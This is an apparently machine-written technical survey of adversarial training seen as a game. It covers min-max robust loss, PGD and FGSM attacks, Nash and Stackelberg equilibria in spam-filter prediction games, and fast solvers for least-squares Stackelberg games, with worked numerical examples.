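# Game-theoretic and convergence analyses of adversarial training

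## Adversarial training as a two-player game

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning classifier so that its answers stay correct when someone tampers with its inputs. In repeated rounds, one algorithm, the attacker, alters the training examples to make the current classifier fail, and a second algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce its errors on the altered examples. The procedure is a game in the mathematical sense because the attacker raises the same measure of error that the second algorithm lowers. Game theory defines what would count as a solution, and optimization theory gives conditions under which training finds one.

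Adversarial training responds to a weakness that neural networks share with simpler classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, change its label for a photograph by altering the photograph by no more than the smallest bit of an 8-bit pixel value. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range made an ordinarily trained network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls manipulating a deployed model's inputs in this way an evasion attack. It also warns that many defenses against attacks on machine learning are supported by their record in practice but not by security proofs.

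### Threat set, adversarial risk and the min-max objective

Take an input $x$, its correct label $y$, and a classifier with parameters $\theta$ that assigns the label $f_\theta(x)$. An adversarial example is a nearby input $x+\delta$ that the classifier gets wrong although it gets $x$ right: $f_\theta(x)=y$ but $f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y$. The threat set $S$ fixes what "nearby" means. It contains every perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker may apply, and for images the usual choice is

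$$S=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

so that no single pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This choice presumes that changes so small leave the true label alone.

Adversarial risk is the expected error when each input gives way to the worst one its threat set allows:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

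Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. An example counts as an error if any allowed perturbation causes a mistake. Since $\delta=0$ is allowed, this includes examples that the classifier already gets wrong. A classifier that errs on 5% of clean inputs and can be made to err on another 40% has an adversarial risk of 45%.

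The error indicator jumps between 0 and 1 and gives gradient methods nothing to follow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore put a smooth surrogate loss in its place and posed the problem that most later work takes as its starting point:

$$\min_{\theta}\rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

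$L$ is typically the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The maximum inside the brackets, called the inner maximization, is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation with the highest loss for the current $\theta$. The minimum outside is the defender's problem. The order matters because the attacker chooses $\delta$ with $\theta$ already fixed. In practice, an average over the training examples replaces the expectation, which gives the robust training loss.

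A small $\rho(\theta)$ guarantees a low error rate against every attack in the threat set, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. With cross-entropy loss, every misclassified example has a loss of at least $\log 2\approx 0.69$, because the correct label got a probability of at most one half. The adversarial risk is therefore at most $\rho(\theta)/0.69$, or about 10% if the true value of $\rho(\theta)$ is 0.07. This guarantee requires the exact inner maximum, which is usually infeasible to compute for a neural network.

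### One iteration of training

The standard approximate attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, it climbs the loss. It starts from a random point in the threat set around $x$ and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. Taking its sign keeps only that direction, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each pixel moves. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then moves any pixel outside its allowed range back to the edge of that range. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon=8$ on the 0–255 pixel scale. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\varepsilon=0.3$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

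Once PGD has produced a perturbation $\hat\delta$, the training algorithm treats it as a constant and takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed input, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\hat\delta,y).$$

Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this step also lowers the worst-case loss. The next iteration attacks the updated classifier afresh.

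A two-feature example illustrates one attack and the weight update that follows. A logistic-regression classifier has weights $w=(2,-1)$ and no intercept, so it predicts $+1$ when $w^\top x>0$. The input $x=(0.5,\,0.2)$ has label $+1$ and a score of 0.8, so it is classified correctly. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, $\alpha=0.1$ and a start at $x$, PGD lowers the first feature and raises the second. After three steps it reaches $(0.2,\,0.5)$, where the score is $-0.1$ and the prediction is wrong. A fourth step would overshoot, and the projection would undo it. A gradient step on the weights at the perturbed point, with $\eta=1$, gives $w\approx(2.10,\,-0.74)$. The signs of the weights are unchanged, so the worst perturbation is the same, but the score there is now about $0.05$ and the classifier is robust on this example. When thousands of examples share the same weights, a step that makes the classifier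 robust on one example can make it lose robustness on another.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does the attacker's part in one step:

$$\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)).$$

The FGSM formula comes from replacing the loss by its linear approximation around $x$. A linear function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and the signs of the gradient identify the corner. For logistic regression the answer is exact, since the gradient's signs are the same everywhere. In classifying 3s and 7s, FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.25$ raised a logistic regression model's error from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network the signs change as the input moves, and a single long step can miss perturbations that several short ones find. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than optimality.

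In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples. They used FGSM because earlier attacks were too slow to run inside a training loop. Training this way reduced error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also suggested that the procedure could be seen as learning to play an adversarial game.

### Best responses, order of moves and equilibrium

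To state that game exactly, let the attacker's strategy be a rule $a$ that assigns a perturbation $a(x,y)\in S$ to every example, and let the defender's strategy be the parameter vector $\theta$. The payoff is the expected loss

$$J(\theta,a)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x+a(x,y),y)\big].$$

The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum. A player's best response is its optimal strategy against a fixed strategy of the other player. The attacker's best response to a fixed $\theta$ picks the worst perturbation separately for each example, so $\max_a J(\theta,a)$ equals $\rho(\theta)$.

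If the defender moves first and the attacker responds, the loss under optimal play is $\min_\theta\max_a J(\theta,a)$. If the attacker has to commit to a rule before seeing the classifier, it is $\max_a\min_\theta J(\theta,a)$. Going second can never hurt, since the second mover knows more and has the same options, so

$$\max_a\min_\theta J(\theta,a)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_a J(\theta,a).$$

The difference between the two sides is the duality gap. When it is zero, the common number is the value of the game.

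A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(\theta^*,a^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$J(\theta^*,a)\le J(\theta^*,a^*)\le J(\theta,a^*)\quad\text{for all }\theta\text{ and }a.$$

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that $(\theta^*, a^*)$ is an equilibrium exactly when $\theta^*$ solves the problem in which the defender moves first, $a^*$ solves the one in which the attacker moves first, and the two problems have equal values. An equilibrium therefore requires a zero duality gap, and the defender's strategy $\theta^*$ is always a min-max solution. However, a min-max solution need not be part of an equilibrium, as a simple children's game shows.

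In matching pennies, each player lays down a coin. Suppose the attacker wins when the coins match and the defender wins when they differ. The entries below are the defender's losses.

| | Attacker: heads | Attacker: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender: heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Defender: tails** | −1 | 1 |

A pure strategy is one definite choice, here heads or tails. With pure strategies, whoever moves second sees the other player's coin and always wins. The defender loses 1 when moving first and wins 1 when moving second, so the duality gap is 2. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in each of the four cells one player would gain by turning their coin over. Both defender choices are still min-max solutions, since each limits the loss to 1 and no pure strategy guarantees a smaller loss.

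Allowing mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over choices, removes the gap. If either player tosses a fair coin, the expected loss is zero whatever the other does. The pair of fair coins is therefore an equilibrium with value 0, and the order of moves no longer matters. This holds even if the second mover knows that the coin is fair, as long as they cannot see how it landed. In adversarial training, the defender's coin corresponds to a randomized classifier, which might pick one of several networks at random for each prediction. An attacker who knows the probabilities but cannot see the draw has to choose one perturbation that does well against the networks on average.

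### Why the defender needs a min-max solution

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) point out in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that adversarial training in its usual form is a sequential game. The first player picks a classifier, and the second chooses perturbations to undermine it. This order fits white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. NIST gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason for studying such attacks. A defender who has to publish the classifier before the attacker moves wants the $\theta$ with the lowest $\rho(\theta)$. This choice and the attacker's best response form a Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when one player commits first and anticipates the other's reply.

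Such a solution exists much more often than a pure Nash equilibrium does. Jin and colleagues illustrate the absence of a pure equilibrium with $\sin(x+y)$, where one player picks $x$ in $[0,2\pi]$ to minimize the sine and the other picks $y$ in the same range to maximize it. Whatever $x$ is, the second player can choose a $y$ that makes the sine equal 1. Every $x$ therefore has a worst case of 1 and is a min-max choice. But there is no pure Nash equilibrium, as in matching pennies, because the sine would have to equal both 1, since $y$ is a best response to $x$, and $-1$, since $x$ is a best response to $y$.

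To guarantee that a min-max solution exists, Jin and colleagues need only a continuous payoff and compact (closed and bounded) strategy sets for both players. Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions because their weights are unbounded. Cross-entropy can keep falling toward zero as the weights grow without reaching it, in which case the defender can come as close as desired to the best worst-case loss but cannot attain it. This is a smaller problem than a duality gap, which rules out even an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies.

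### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether the game has an equilibrium, whether the training algorithm reaches a solution, and whether the trained classifier resists every allowed attack are separate questions. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) moves between the first two in a few lines. It cites as a classical result that the solution of a zero-sum min-max problem is a Nash equilibrium, and proposes finding the best attack for the current model, retraining against it, and repeating until the pair reaches equilibrium. The classical result holds when the duality gap is zero, as with suitable convex-concave payoffs (bowl-shaped in the defender's choice and dome-shaped in the attacker's) or with mixed strategies. The loss of a neural network generally has neither shape. Matching pennies restricted to pure strategies meets none of these conditions,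 and players who alternate best responses in that game cycle forever without reaching an equilibrium.

Even where an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, construct a game with linear classifiers that has a unique and provably robust pure equilibrium, and prove that alternating best responses can still fail to converge. With neural networks, alternating gradient steps can also cycle or settle at points without equilibrium guarantees, according to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Finding a global min-max solution is NP-hard in general, so convergence theorems have to assume special structure or prove convergence to something weaker, such as a stationary point, where the relevant gradient is zero but the loss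 need not be at its minimum.

A network can resist the attack used in training and still fail against a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples, and its accuracy was 95.1% on new FGSM examples but 0.0% under PGD with the same $\varepsilon$. The network had learned to handle only the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces, and the robust training loss, computed with the true inner maximum, had stayed high. The same architecture trained with PGD kept 50.0% accuracy against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. Accuracy against any one attack is only an upper bound on accuracy against the worst attack, so a better attack could lower the 20-step figure further. Experiments by Mądry and colleagues suggest that other gradient-based attacks would not lower it much.

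Solving the game exactly would not guarantee robustness either, because the lowest achievable worst-case loss may be large. In the same experiments, small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting a single class for every input. Such a classifier is useless, but it may be close to the best defense available to a network with too little capacity.

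## Stackelberg prediction games, where the learner commits first

Spam filters faced attackers long before image classifiers did. Once a filter is in use, spammers learn which messages it blocks and rewrite them, and for years operators could respond only by rebuilding the filter by hand. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled this in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters data to produce false negatives, such as spam that passes for ordinary mail.

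The alterations can be slight. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked a naive Bayes filter, a simple probabilistic classifier, by adding to each spam message one word common in legitimate mail. This raised the share of spam the filter missed from 19% to 50%.

Computing an equilibrium of such a game quickly becomes very complex, so Dalvi and colleagues settled for a step-by-step scheme. The classifier trains on clean data, the adversary computes its best attack on that classifier, and the classifier computes its best response to the attack. In their spam experiments, the resulting classifier could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way. The players can keep alternating, but further rounds may make the classifier worse, as an example below shows.

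### Two players with different costs

Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), made the order of moves explicit. The learner is the leader and commits to a model $w$. The follower, whom later papers call the data provider, sees $w$ and alters the data to suit its own interests. The learner anticipates this and solves

$$\min_{w}\; c_L\big(w,\hat X^*(w)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat X^*(w)\in\arg\min_{\hat X}\; c_P(w,\hat X),$$

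where $c_L$ and $c_P$ are the two players' costs and $\hat X$ is the altered data. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimization problem appears as a constraint inside another.

The min-max problem of adversarial training is the special case in which $c_P=-c_L$ and $\hat X$ must stay within the threat set. In a prediction game, the two costs need not be opposites. For example, a spammer wants its own messages read but gains nothing from the filter's other mistakes. Each change to a message also costs the spammer something, since a heavily disguised advertisement sells less, and this cost replaces the hard limit $\varepsilon$. The game is then no longer zero-sum, so the players don't compete over a single value.

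### A worked example

Take one data point with feature $x=1$ and true value 1. The learner predicts $w\hat x$, where $\hat x$ is the feature after manipulation. The provider would like the prediction to be 0 and minimizes

$$(w\hat x)^2+\gamma(\hat x-1)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat x=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+w^2}.$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets the provider's penalty for manipulation. The more weight the learner puts on the feature, the further the provider shrinks it. With $\gamma=1$, the prediction after manipulation is $w/(1+w^2)$, which has a maximum of $1/2$ at $w=1$. The learner's best commitment is therefore $w=1$, with a squared error of $1/4$.

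Now suppose the learner does not anticipate the provider and refits to the last manipulated data. Fitting the clean data also gives $w=1$, so the learner happens to start at the best commitment. But each refit replaces $w$ with $1/\hat x = 1+w^2$.

| Round | $w$ | Provider's $\hat x$ | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/5 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 5 | 1/26 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
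| 4 | 26 | 1/677 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

Each refit would bring the error to zero if the provider did not respond. Here the weight grows without limit and the error approaches 1, whereas best responses in zero-sum adversarial training can cycle.

At $w=1$, with $\hat x$ held at $1/2$, the slope of the squared error is $-1/2$, so increasing the weight appears to reduce the error. But the provider's reaction to the larger weight exactly cancels this reduction, so the true slope is zero. With different costs, the learner can no longer treat the manipulation as a constant, as adversarial training does, and must also differentiate through the provider's response.

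### Simultaneous moves

It makes sense for the learner to commit first if the provider can inspect the model. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) instead studied the game in which both players choose at once, whose natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. They identified conditions under which the equilibrium is unique and derived two training methods that find it, Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine. They tested both on email spam.

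In the example, an equilibrium needs $w=1/\hat x$ and $\hat x=\gamma/(\gamma+w^2)$ at the same time. Together these give

$$w^2-\gamma w+\gamma=0,$$

which has no real solution when $\gamma$ is between 0 and 4. Cheap manipulation thus rules out a pure equilibrium, although the best commitment still exists. At $\gamma=4$ there is one equilibrium, at $w=2$, and above 4 there are two. With $\gamma=4.5$ they lie at $w=1.5$ and $w=3$, and the learner's error is zero at both. But if the learner plays 3 while the provider expects 1.5 and picks $\hat x=2/3$, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 1. A unique equilibrium spares the players this coordination problem.

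Standard theorems guarantee an equilibrium when each player's set of choices is closed, bounded and convex, and each player's cost function is continuous and convex in that player's own choice. The example with $\gamma=1$ lacks an equilibrium only because $w$ is unbounded. Capping the size of $w$ at 10 restores an equilibrium, but that equilibrium is at the cap and has a squared error of 0.81, more than three times that of the best commitment.

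Uniqueness requires stronger conditions, and one that suffices, from Rosen (1965), is that a certain matrix of second derivatives of the players' costs is positive definite. Roughly, each player's cost must curve more strongly in that player's own choice than it shifts with the other's. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) applies this condition to a related game. Regularization helps because it adds curvature. Adding a penalty of $0.1w^2$ to the learner's cost in the example gives exactly one equilibrium, at $w\approx1.57$, with a squared error of about 0.30.

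### Repeated refitting and performative prediction

Data can react to a model without anyone attacking it. For example, a navigation app slows down the fastest road by sending every driver there. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such feedback, which includes strategic manipulation. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that its own deployment produces.

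Repeated refitting searches for a stable model, and it converges when the loss is sufficiently strongly convex and the data respond smoothly enough. In the worked example with $\gamma=1$ and no penalty, $w=1$ is optimal but no stable model exists, so the refits diverge. With the penalty of $0.1w^2$, refitting gives weights of 0.91, 1.37 and 1.57 and settles at the equilibrium.

The learner can do better still by committing to $w\approx0.78$, which gives a loss of about 0.33, including the penalty, compared with 0.55 at the stable point. The learner can confirm that a model is stable by refitting it once on the data it induces. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing how the data would change under every alternative.

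### Solving the least-squares game

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, and Brückner and Scheffer restricted themselves to simple classes of games. In 2020 Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding showed that one class has an efficient global solution. The model is linear, both players use squared loss, and the provider has a target $z_i$ for each example. It minimizes $(w^\top\hat x_i-z_i)^2+\gamma\|\hat x_i-x_i\|^2$. Writing $\alpha=\|w\|^2/\gamma$, the prediction after its best response is

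$$w^\top\hat x_i=\frac{w^\top x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha},$$

a weighted average of the clean prediction and the provider's target. Large weights pull the average toward the target.

Substituting this formula removes the inner problem. The learner has to minimize a ratio of two quadratic functions of $w$ and $\alpha$, subject to the single quadratic constraint $\|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha$. The problem is not convex, but a result called the S-lemma turns it into a convex one. To prove that no model has a loss below $\mu$, it is enough to find one multiplier $\lambda$ that makes a certain quadratic expression nonnegative everywhere. In the worked example with $\gamma=1$, the values $\mu=1/4$ and $\lambda=1$ do this:

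$$(w-1-\alpha)^2-\tfrac14(1+\alpha)^2+(w^2-\alpha)=\tfrac12(2w-1-\alpha)^2+\tfrac14(1-\alpha)^2\;\ge\;0.$$

Every actual model has $\alpha=w^2$, so the third term on the left is zero. Dividing by $(1+\alpha)^2$ then shows that the loss is at least $1/4$.

Finding the best $\mu$ and $\lambda$ is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem whose constraint is that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Bishop and colleagues guessed a value of the loss, solved an SDP to learn whether the guess was too high or too low, halved the interval, and repeated. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, found that this took about 30 SDPs for each of their test problems. They made the guessed value a variable of the program, so one SDP suffices. They then diagonalized parts of its matrices to obtain a second-order cone program (SOCP),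 a simpler convex problem that solvers handle much faster.

On synthetic data with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the halving method took 7,496 seconds, the single SDP 178 seconds and the SOCP 0.37 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that the SOCP is more than 20,000 times faster than the halving method, but the speedup falls to roughly 9,700 times if we include the 0.41 seconds taken by the spectral decomposition needed to set up the SOCP. With 6,000 features, the decomposition took about 11 seconds and the SOCP about 3.

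A reformulation from 2022 by Wang, Huang and others gets rid of cone programs altogether. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, set it out and build on it. With the new variables

$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1},$$

the constraint becomes $\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$, and the learner's loss becomes

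$$\Big\|\tfrac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}X\tilde w+\tfrac{\tilde\alpha}{2}z-\big(y-\tfrac z2\big)\Big\|^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the examples and $y$ and $z$ collect the true values and the targets. The learner now has an ordinary least-squares problem on the surface of a sphere. The point $\tilde\alpha=1$ stands for infinitely large weights, and the diverging refits in the worked example head toward it.

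The algorithm of Wei and colleagues keeps two copies of the unknown vector. One solves the least-squares problem without the sphere constraint, the other is a projection onto the sphere, and a correction updated at each iteration brings the two closer together. The least-squares step uses the same matrix every time, so the algorithm factorizes it only once, at the start. The table compares the algorithm's run times in seconds for $\gamma=0.1$ with those of the SOCP and of LTRSR, an older iterative solver for the sphere problem.

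| Features | Examples | Nonzero entries | SOCP | LTRSR | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | all | 27.2 | 4.9 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | all | 31.1 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 1% | 572 | 29.9 | 70.1 |
| 30,000 | 15,000 | 0.01% | 342 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 30,000 | 90,000 | 0.01% | 490 | 2.8 | 9.0 |

The new method is always faster than the SOCP here, but it is faster than the older iterative solver only when the data are very sparse and there are fewer examples than features. The large speedups come mostly from the sphere formulation, which both iterative solvers use.

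"Global optimality" in this work means the lowest loss that any linear model can reach on the given sample, if the provider's targets and $\gamma$ are right. Wang and colleagues prove it for the SDP and the SOCP. The proof for the 2026 algorithm is incomplete. Wei and colleagues show that every limit point is a stationary point on the sphere, and then argue that a stationary point must be a global optimum, which the worked example contradicts. Its sphere is a circle with two stationary points, $w=1$ with loss $1/4$ and $w=-1$ with loss $9/4$. The algorithm converges to $w=-1$ if it starts exactly there with the correction at zero and a penalty parameter of 5. A small displacement along the circle grows and lets it escape, so the failure may be rare in practice. In tests on real datasets, the algorithm's loss matched the SOCP's to within 0.01%.

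None of these reformulations works for neural networks. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) handles more general games by approximating the attacker's response with a fixed number of gradient steps and differentiating through them. One version stores every step, which is fast but uses a lot of memory. The other uses less memory, but its running time grows with the dimension of the attack. Both follow the learner's gradient, so they can end at a local optimum when the problem is nonconvex.

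### If the premises fail

Stackelberg solutions assume that the learner knows the provider's costs. Suppose the learner in the worked example believes that $\gamma=4$ and commits to $w=2$, expecting no error. If the true value is $1/4$, the squared error is 0.78, although a learner who knew the true value could have limited it to 0.56. The least-squares experiments use simulated adversaries, so they do not test this risk against real ones. On a dataset of wine ratings, for instance, Wang and colleagues modeled a provider who wants every wine rated below 6 to score 6.

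Rios Insua and colleagues consider common knowledge of costs unrealistic in security, where adversaries conceal information. They propose a Bayesian alternative called adversarial risk analysis. In its simplest form, the learner puts a probability distribution on the attacker's costs, works out the attack each cost implies, and picks the model with the lowest expected loss. If $\gamma$ is equally likely to be $1/4$ or 4, the best commitment in the example is $w=1$, with an expected squared error of 0.34. Optimizing for either value alone would raise the expected error to 0.42 or 0.39. However, the method needs a reasonable starting distribution. An attacker may also reason about the learner's beliefs, and modeling this can lead to an infinite hierarchy of decision problems.

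The assumption that the attacker knows the classifier is also questionable. Email providers do not publish their filters, and Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called perfect knowledge unrealistic. But secrecy offers limited protection, because an attacker who can query a classifier can learn about it from its outputs. Lowd and Meek showed that linear classifiers are vulnerable even under this weaker assumption.

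Another assumption is that the provider responds optimally. This is safe for the learner in a zero-sum game, because a suboptimal response does less damage. When the game is not zero-sum, a provider who errs can do more harm than a rational one. At $w=1$ in the example, the learner's error is $1/4$ if the provider responds optimally, but it rises to 1 if the provider moves the feature further than is worthwhile, all the way to 0.

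The provider may have several equally good responses. Suppose that disguising a message costs a spammer exactly as much as getting it through is worth. The spammer is then indifferent between disguising the message and leaving it alone, but the filter's error depends on which the spammer does. As Naveiro and Ríos Insua explain, an optimistic solution assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, and a pessimistic one assumes that the follower breaks them against the leader. The least-squares game avoids ties because a positive $\gamma$ makes the provider's best response unique.

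### Several learners, one attacker

Spammers rarely tailor a message to one filter. In the game of Tong and colleagues, $N$ learners choose linear models at the same time. An attacker then sees all the models and makes one set of manipulated data to use against everyone. The attacker's best response again has a closed formula, but each learner's resulting cost is intractable. Tong and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound. Apart from a constant, the bound for learner $i$ is

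$$\|Xw_i-y\|^2+\frac{\beta}{\gamma^2}\|z-y\|^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}(w_j^\top w_i)^2,$$

where $\beta$ is the probability that a test example comes from the attacker. The sum penalizes large weights, and it also penalizes a learner whose weights align with those of the others.

If the columns of $X$ are linearly independent and the weights come from a closed, bounded and convex set, the game with these bounds as costs has exactly one Nash equilibrium. All learners choose the same model in it, the solution of one convex problem:

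$$\min_w\;\|Xw-y\|^2+\frac{\beta(N+1)}{2\gamma^2}\|z-y\|^2\,\|w\|^4.$$

The penalty rises with the number of learners, because a manipulation that works on many learners is worth more to the attacker. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, models trained this way were much more robust than models with standard regularization.

The uniqueness proof covers the game with the upper bounds, not the original game, and the two can have different solutions. For a single learner that is certain to be attacked, with $\gamma=1$, solving the convex problem for the worked example gives $w\approx0.59$. The squared error after the provider responds is then about 0.32, compared with $1/4$ for the exact Stackelberg solution.

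## When deterministic classifiers have a Nash equilibrium

In adversarial training the game is zero-sum again, with a hard limit $\varepsilon$ on each perturbation. Two theorems differ on whether it has a pure Nash equilibrium. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, proved that no deterministic classifier can be part of an equilibrium. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that an equilibrium with a deterministic classifier exists. Both theorems concern two classes, but Pinot and colleagues also penalize the attacker for moving points.

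### Two Gaussians and a free attack

Suppose two classes, $-1$ and $+1$, are equally common and each example has one feature $x$. Within each class, $x$ is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean equal to the class label. On clean data the best classifier predicts $+1$ when $x>0$. Its error is $\Phi(-1)\approx 0.16$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

Now suppose the attacker can move every point by up to $\varepsilon=0.5$ without penalty. It can shift class $+1$ left and class $-1$ right by 0.5, which puts the means at $0.5$ and $-0.5$. The more likely class still changes at 0, so the threshold 0 is the defender's best response to this attack. The attack is also a best response to the threshold, because it moves every correctly classified point within 0.5 of the threshold to the wrong side. The attack and the threshold therefore form a pure Nash equilibrium, with an error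 of $\Phi(-0.5)\approx 0.31$.

This equilibrium also implies that any classifier, however complex, errs at least 31% of the time on the shifted data. With $\varepsilon=1$, the attacker can make the two Gaussians coincide, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

### The attacker pays for each move

Pinot and colleagues keep the limit $\varepsilon$ and subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff:

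$$R_{\text{adv}}(h,\phi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\phi),\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

Here $R_{\text{adv}}(h,\phi)$ is the error of classifier $h$ under attack $\phi$. The penalty $\Omega$ is either the share of points the attacker moves (the mass penalty) or the average distance it moves them (the norm penalty). The mass penalty might represent a limit on queries to the classifier. The defender can use the sign of any continuous function as its classifier, and both classes can occur anywhere in the input space. Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium under either penalty.

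For the mass penalty, the proof starts from the attacker's best response to a given $h$. Points of class $+1$ fall into three groups:

- If $h$ already misclassifies the point, the attacker leaves it alone, since a move costs $\lambda$ and gains nothing.
- If the point is correctly classified and no allowed move can flip it, the attacker also leaves it alone.
- If the point is correctly classified and an allowed move can flip it, the attacker moves it across the boundary, gaining 1 and paying $\lambda$.

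The attack moves every $+1$ point out of the strip just inside the region where $h$ predicts $+1$, because points there are close enough to the boundary to cross it. The $-1$ points in the strip stay, because $h$ already misclassifies them. The strip then holds only $-1$ points, but $h$ labels it $+1$. A best response gives every region the label of its more common class, so the defender gains by relabeling the strip $-1$. Hence $h$ is not a best response to the attack, and no equilibrium can include it.

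Under the norm penalty, the attacker moves points only as far as the boundary, where points of either class count as misclassified. This also leaves no points in the strip. Pinot and colleagues assume $\varepsilon\le 1$, so the penalty for reaching the boundary never exceeds the gain.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the attack moves the $+1$ points between 0 and 0.5 left by 0.5 and the $-1$ points between $-0.5$ and 0 right by 0.5, so that they all cross the threshold. If the defender then swaps the labels on these two intervals, its error against this attack falls from 0.31 to 0.07. The new classifier predicts $-1$ below $-0.5$, $+1$ from $-0.5$ to 0, $-1$ from 0 to 0.5, and $+1$ above 0.5. But a different attack raises its error to 0.50, far above the 0.31 that the plain threshold guarantees.

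The theorem has an exception that Pinot and colleagues do not mention. The proof requires a decision boundary, which a classifier that always predicts the same class does not have. Suppose $+1$ is the more likely label at every $x$. Always predicting $+1$ is then the best response to clean data. No perturbation can change that classifier's predictions, so the attacker's only best response is to leave the data alone. These two strategies form an equilibrium for any $\lambda$. The exception does not affect the Gaussian example, because each label is more likely at some $x$.

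### Is the free-attack equilibrium trivial?

Pinot and colleagues call the equilibrium of the unpenalized game trivial and pathological, because the attacker loses nothing by making pointless attacks. They argue that such an attacker would have to alter every image a self-driving car's camera might receive on any trip. This is a fair criticism of the attacker's realism. In the Gaussian example, the attacker moves every point, but only about 15% of them go from correctly classified to misclassified.

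The other moves still matter to the defender because they refill the strips beside the boundary with points of the right class, so relabeling no longer helps. It is also normal for an attacker to be indifferent between several best responses in an equilibrium, as both players are in matching pennies when they flip fair coins.

A small penalty on attacks removes the exact equilibrium but leaves an approximate one, in which neither player can gain much by deviating. Suppose the attacker still shifts every point under the mass penalty, so its payoff is $0.31-\lambda$. The defender still cannot gain by leaving the threshold 0, because the penalty does not depend on the classifier. The attacker's best payoff against that threshold is about $0.31-0.15\lambda$, which it gets by moving only the 15% of points that flip. It therefore gains about $0.85\lambda$ by deviating, which is less than one percentage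 point of error when $\lambda=0.01$. "Trivial" is thus too harsh a word for a result that gives the exact value of the game without a penalty and nearly the value of the game with a small one.

### Pairing points of opposite classes

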